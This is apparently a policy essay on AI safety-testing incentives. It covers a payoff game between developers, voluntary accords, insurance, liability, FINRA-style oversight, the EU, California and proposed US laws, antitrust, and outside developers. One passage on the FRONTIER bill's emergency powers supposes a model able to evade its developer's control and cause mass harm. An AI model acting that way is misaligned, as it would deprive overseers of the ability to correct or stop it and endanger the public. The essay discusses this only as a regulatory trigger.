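If developer 2 tests, developer 1 gets 3 by testing and 4 by skipping, because skipping lets it reach customers first. If developer 2 skips, developer 1 gets 1 by testing and 2 by skipping. Developer 1 therefore gets 1 more by skipping in either case, and developer 2 faces the same choice. Both skip and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both tested. A promise to test doesn't help, since each still gains 1 by breaking it.

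Any penalty above 1 for skipping makes testing the better choice whatever the rival does. With a penalty of 1.5, for example, a developer gets 3 for testing and 2.5 for skipping if its rival tests, and 1 for testing and 0.5 for skipping if its rival skips. Both developers therefore test, and each gets 3 instead of the 2 it would get if both skipped without a penalty. Neither incurs the penalty. A developer can therefore sincerely ask for a law that would bind it and still decline to follow the same rule alone.

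If inspectors catch only one in four developers who skip a requirement, the penalty must be four times as large to have the same effect as a certain one.

### What the safety game leaves out

Developers release models repeatedly, so a rival can respond to a broken promise. Suppose each developer tests its models until the other skips testing, and then skips in every later round. Skipping first then brings a gain of 1 now and a loss of 1 in every later round. If a developer values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before, the later losses add up to *d*/(1 − *d*), which exceeds the gain when *d* is above one half. Developers that value later rounds this much could keep the agreement without any outside penalty, if each could see whether the other had tested. A developer that expects the next model to decide the race will give later rounds little weight, so it has less reason to keep the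 agreement.

Customers may also care about safety. If cautious banks refuse untested models, the payoff from being the only company to skip testing might fall from 4 to 2.5, and testing would then be the better choice against a rival that tests. The risk of accidents also affects a company's decision to skip testing, but only through the damage the company itself would suffer. A serious accident at one company could bring restrictions on all of them, and the company that caused it would bear only part of that burden.

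A developer can also run the required test without trying hard to draw out the model's capabilities, pass, and save most of the time a good test would take. The penalty therefore has to cover bad tests as well as missing ones, which requires an agreed description of a good test.

At the end of 2026 the United States was trying an agreement with no formal penalty. Six companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary and covers internal controls, board oversight and audits (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The vice president presented it as working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026). On 3 December, company leaders and the chairs of the government's AI task force set deadlines for what *Trump AI Task Force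 Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026), quoting Semafor, calls a "nonbinding accord". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026).

Meta's participation is a gain because it refused to sign the EU's code of practice. But a company that misses a deadline risks bad publicity and annoying the administration, but not a fine. The accord also can't make companies act on auditors' findings. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, says outside testers alone can't change companies' behaviour. Her proposals include agreed measurement standards and a duty to fix the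 faults that testers find.

### Buyers, insurers and courts

In telecoms, mobile operators enforce certification by refusing to sell uncertified phones. No group of buyers has similar power over AI developers, who sell directly to millions of people and to businesses in every industry and can do without any one group.

Governments are the group most likely to set a common condition. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would override some state AI laws but leave states free to set rules for the AI they buy. A state could then refuse to buy models from a developer that lacks an accredited audit. The effect depends on how much the state buys. Losing a customer that provides 5% of yearly revenue costs a developer about 18 days' sales, which may be less than it expects to gain by releasing a month early.

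Insurers have helped bring about common safety requirements in other industries. In the 1890s, American fire insurers funded the first electrical safety laboratory, now called UL, because they had to pay for fires caused by faulty wiring. An insurer that covered AI developers would also want accurate tests, whereas an auditor hired by the developer can lose business by being strict.

But an insurance premium may be too small to change a developer's decision. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $2 billion in damage. The expected claim is $20 million a year, and a test that halves the risk saves the insurer $10 million on average. A developer that expects to earn an extra $100 million by skipping the test would pay the higher premium. Insurers also have few past AI disasters from which to estimate the risk, and the worst cases could bankrupt the insurer as well as the developer.

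Insurers care only about damage that their customers have to pay for, so insurance depends on liability. In December, three members of the House published a draft of the SAFE AI Act, which would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). This would shift more of the cost of an accident onto the developer that skipped the test, without a legislature having to specify the test in advance.

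Liability would also give developers a reason to adopt a common standard, because courts often treat compliance with industry practice as evidence of reasonable care. American courts don't treat it as conclusive, since a whole industry can be careless. Liability's main weakness is that it applies after the harm. Victims may struggle to prove that a model caused an attack when a person also took part, and a company can't pay more than it owns. A developer with $50 billion in assets would lose no more from a $500 billion disaster than from a $50 billion one.

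### How FINRA gets its power

FINRA, the model for Hassabis's proposed standards body, is a private organisation whose members can't safely ignore it. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to a registered association, and FINRA is the only one. A firm that FINRA expels generally has to stop trading securities for the public. In the safety game, expulsion would be a penalty far above 1.

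The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. FINRA's authority comes from the SEC, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The Cato Institute says industry participants help write rules, inspect firms and discipline or expel members, while the SEC reviews the rules and keeps authority over important decisions.

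Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would have neither support. A developer it expelled could still release its next model the same day. That developer might lose some cautious customers and access to shared incident reports, but the threat of expulsion would deter it only if those losses outweighed the gain from skipping the requirements.

A true self-regulatory organisation for AI would need an act of Congress. The White House plan that Bloomberg described in July would have put one under the SEC. Fortune (2026) calls the SEC the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate powers to such organisations, although the Commodity Futures Trading Commission supervises a similar body for futures brokers. Neither agency has authority over AI models.

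### Should AI copy FINRA?

The main arguments for copying FINRA are speed and expertise. Federal agencies usually take years to write a rule, and a model may be obsolete within months. Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) defends the idea partly because AI develops faster than ordinary rulemaking. An industry-funded body could also pay enough to compete with developers for staff. Thomas (2026) says in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that he proposed a federally supervised body in April, three months before Hassabis did. An article in Lawfare adds that most large developers already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, so part of the organisation exists. Federal supervision would make the members' rules binding and let the government reject or change them.

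In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations called a FINRA-style body reporting to the SEC "a reasonable answer to a real coordination problem", but listed five difficulties, the first of which is independence. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that sold bonds paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. FINRA has more public governors than industry ones, but public governors can also develop conflicts of interest.

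The other difficulties are specific to AI. Unlike FINRA's inspections, an AI body's tests would produce national security secrets, which foreign spies would want. Allied governments may not accept an American industry body as the judge of international standards. METR and the government institutes have found that evaluators depend on developers for access and that frontier models are hard to measure.

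The Council on Foreign Relations would separate the writing of safety specifications from the evaluations and the shared test equipment to protect independence. Only funders outside the industry would pay for the specifications, while developers could pay for equipment that all evaluators use. Telecom's arrangement is looser, but a weak phone specification mostly hurts the companies that wrote it.

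The number of members also affects whether a body can credibly threaten expulsion. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms and can expel one without much effect on the market or its own budget. A body of frontier AI developers might have six members. Expelling one could remove a sixth of its income and take a product away from hundreds of millions of users, so members may doubt that it would ever expel anyone. A body this small would probably need milder penalties that it could use often, such as daily fines or a delay to one release.

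Some critics object to FINRA itself. A 2025 Washington Examiner article attacked such bodies as opaque and unaccountable holders of government power. In November 2024, a federal appeals court blocked FINRA from expelling a broker before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body probably can't hold so much power without government supervision. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, sees the AI plan as a search for a middle option between free markets and direct control. The plan's designers would have to leave the most serious decisions, such as blocking a model, to the government or make them subject to quick government review.

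### When could a government stop a model?

Two laws already give developers reasons to follow common requirements, and American legislators were considering stronger ones. The table compares these laws with the July version of the FRONTIER bill and with a draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress and Politico published in October.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER bill (July 2026) | Anthropic's draft (October 2026) |
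|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Law | Law | Proposed, with a newer version | Not introduced |
| Licence for outside evaluators | No, but the Commission can appoint experts | No, and no outside audit required | Yes, for those assessing the largest developers | No, they register and certify themselves |
| Who can stop a model | The European Commission | Nobody under this law | The Commerce Secretary | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |
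| Ground for stopping it | A breach of the Act or a serious systemic risk | None | Imminent catastrophic risk | Foreseeable and imminent catastrophic risk |

The EU can make access to its market depend on compliance. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a general-purpose model, and require its developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million.

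California relies more on disclosure. As passed in 2025, SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical incidents to the state. A violation can cost up to $1 million. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the means to check their claims. SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. Disclosure makes it harder for a developer to hide that it broke its commitments, but does little about a developer whose commitments were too weak.

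The July FRONTIER bill would go further. Large developers would need a yearly outside audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed evaluator to judge whether their frameworks are good enough. The evaluator would propose its own methods and have to prove that it is independent of the industry. The Foundation for American Innovation prefers this approach to writing detailed technical standards into law, presumably because Congress could not keep such standards up to date.

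An evaluator could lose its licence if the models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the fault and the developer had failed to fix it. In return, the bill would protect licensed evaluators from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Although few firms might accept the work without this protection, it would mean that an evaluator that missed a danger risked its licence but not its assets.

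Violations such as refusing an evaluator access could cost $1 million a day. The smallest company in the top tier has revenue of about $4.6 million a day, so it would lose more than a fifth of that, while a company ten times as large would lose about 2%. The bill doesn't specify a fine for a bad assessment. The developer would have to state how it planned to respond, and the evaluator would comment on the plan. The regulator could write rules requiring corrections, but without them bad publicity would be the main penalty until the danger became imminent.

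The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a present or impending danger that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. If an evaluator finds that a model can evade its developer's control and might soon cause such harm, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can suspend the model immediately for up to 45 days and then issue 90-day orders, but each renewal requires new findings. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison.

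Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator would have the same 72 hours to report, but the Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal court to issue a blocking order. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider the harm the order would do to the developer and its users. The draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. It also gives the department no power to set standards for evaluators.

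Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that developers could pay their evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects unlicensed auditors to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Accreditation reduces this danger in phone testing.

In June, Anthropic called for mandatory independent tests and legal authority for the government to block or delay dangerous models (Quartz, 2026). The October draft still contains both, but makes that authority much harder to use. Hashim acknowledges that the draft is better than the July bill in some ways, including its rules on company security and on AI that automates AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the section that overrides state laws.

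The argument for the court is serious. Under the July bill, a developer could not normally ask a judge to review the first 45-day suspension until the government had issued a final order. An official could use the power against a company for political reasons, and 45 days is a long time in this market. A court that had to decide within a few days and weigh the harm on both sides would be a better safeguard than either text provides.

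Congress had passed none of this by early December. The House referred the July bill to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, has since published a revised version, which Hashim and colleagues compare with two newer proposals. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. None of the three would override stronger state laws, whereas the July bill aimed to override those of California, New York and Illinois, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

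### Can rivals legally agree to test or wait?

Developers that privately agree to adopt and keep common requirements may break antitrust law, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, a law article, identifies antitrust as the central legal limit on self-regulation in AI. The threats that would make a private agreement effective, such as withholding membership, certification or market access, are also ways to exclude a competitor.

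The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to do. A common test method that anyone may use is fairly safe, because each company still decides when to release its model. An agreement not to release a model until it passes the test is riskier. An agreement to delay all releases until March looks much like a cartel's agreement to limit supply, whatever its purpose. A promise to deny computing power to uncertified rivals could count as a boycott.

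A safety motive may not protect an agreement between developers from antitrust law. In 1978, the US Supreme Court heard a case about an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. Developers that agreed to slow down because racing is unsafe would be making an argument similar to the association's.

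Developers could reduce their antitrust risk by asking the Justice Department to review their plan in advance, as the promoters of the 3G patent platforms did. American law also limits the damages a standards body can owe if it notifies the government of its work, but this protection doesn't extend to the companies that take part. The telecom antitrust cases suggest further precautions, including written procedures, open membership and a right of appeal to somebody outside the founding companies.

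Developers would face less antitrust risk if Congress required the tests, because they would be obeying a law instead of making a private agreement. Courts have also given some protection from antitrust suits to conduct that the SEC closely supervises. Public supervision can therefore provide both the penalty and much of the legal protection that private rivals lack. The July FRONTIER bill protects evaluators from lawsuits but contains no antitrust exemption for developers that want to agree on a delay.

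### The cost to smaller and open-weight developers

Much of the cost of an audit doesn't depend on the company's size. A $5 million audit equals 0.1% of yearly revenue for a company that earns $5 billion and 10% for one that earns $50 million. Even a well-meant requirement can therefore protect the largest developers from competition.

The July bill tries to avoid this with tiered requirements. Any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and disclose critical incidents. Only companies with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years must undergo a yearly audit. Representative Scott Franklin, a supporter, says on Rep. Jay Obernolte's website that tying the duties to research spending spares smaller innovators. Industry critics of an earlier draft objected to an "aggressive auditing regime",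 according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

The thresholds leave gaps, however. A company would need an audit only if it exceeded both the revenue and the spending limits, so a laboratory that spent $5 billion before selling anything would not need one. Anthropic's June proposal would cover such a laboratory because it applied to companies that exceeded either of its limits. The July bill would let the regulator raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if better methods let developers build dangerous models with less computing power, those models would fall outside the law.

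Open-weight models are also harder to stop after release. An emergency order under the July bill would normally extend to modified versions of a banned model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. Someone who had downloaded the weights independently could probably keep using them. Open-weight models therefore have to be tested before release for the test to be useful, so delay hurts their developers more than it hurts a company that can release a model to a few customers and withdraw it.

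### Developers outside the agreement

A company that stays outside a mobile standard mostly harms itself, but an AI developer that stays outside common safety requirements can gain from other companies' restraint. If the penalty in the safety game applied only to developer 1, developer 1 would test and get 1, while developer 2 would skip testing and get 4. With no penalty at all, developer 1 would get 2, so it would have good reason to campaign against the law.

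Market-access rules help because they apply to anyone who sells in the market. The EU's Act covers foreign developers that offer models in the EU, and the July FRONTIER bill covers any frontier developer that operates in US interstate or foreign commerce. A Chinese company that wanted American customers would in principle have to meet the same requirements as OpenAI. But collecting a fine from a company with no American assets would be difficult, and the law would have little effect on models that people download from abroad.

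How much an outsider matters also depends on how far behind it is. A 30-day test lets an outsider take the lead only if it is less than 30 days behind. An indefinite pause would be harder to sustain, because every outsider would eventually catch up. Without China's agreement, developers could therefore accept a short, predictable test, but probably not a long delay.

Chinese developers may have their own reasons to join. Companies such as Huawei put great effort into 3GPP because its standards opened foreign markets to them, and a recognised safety certificate might open foreign markets to AI companies too. The Chinese developer Zhipu signed the safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit. China also requires many public AI services to pass a security assessment before launch, so its companies are used to conditions on release, although these rules deal largely with content.

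In September 2026, Elon Musk proposed that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four of the leading Chinese companies" test each other's models before release, Rubio-Licht reports. Rivals have the skill and motive to find faults, but they also have a motive to exaggerate them, and early access to a competitor's model could reveal how it works. American and Chinese companies might find it easier to leave the tests to institutes in their own countries and exchange test methods and results.
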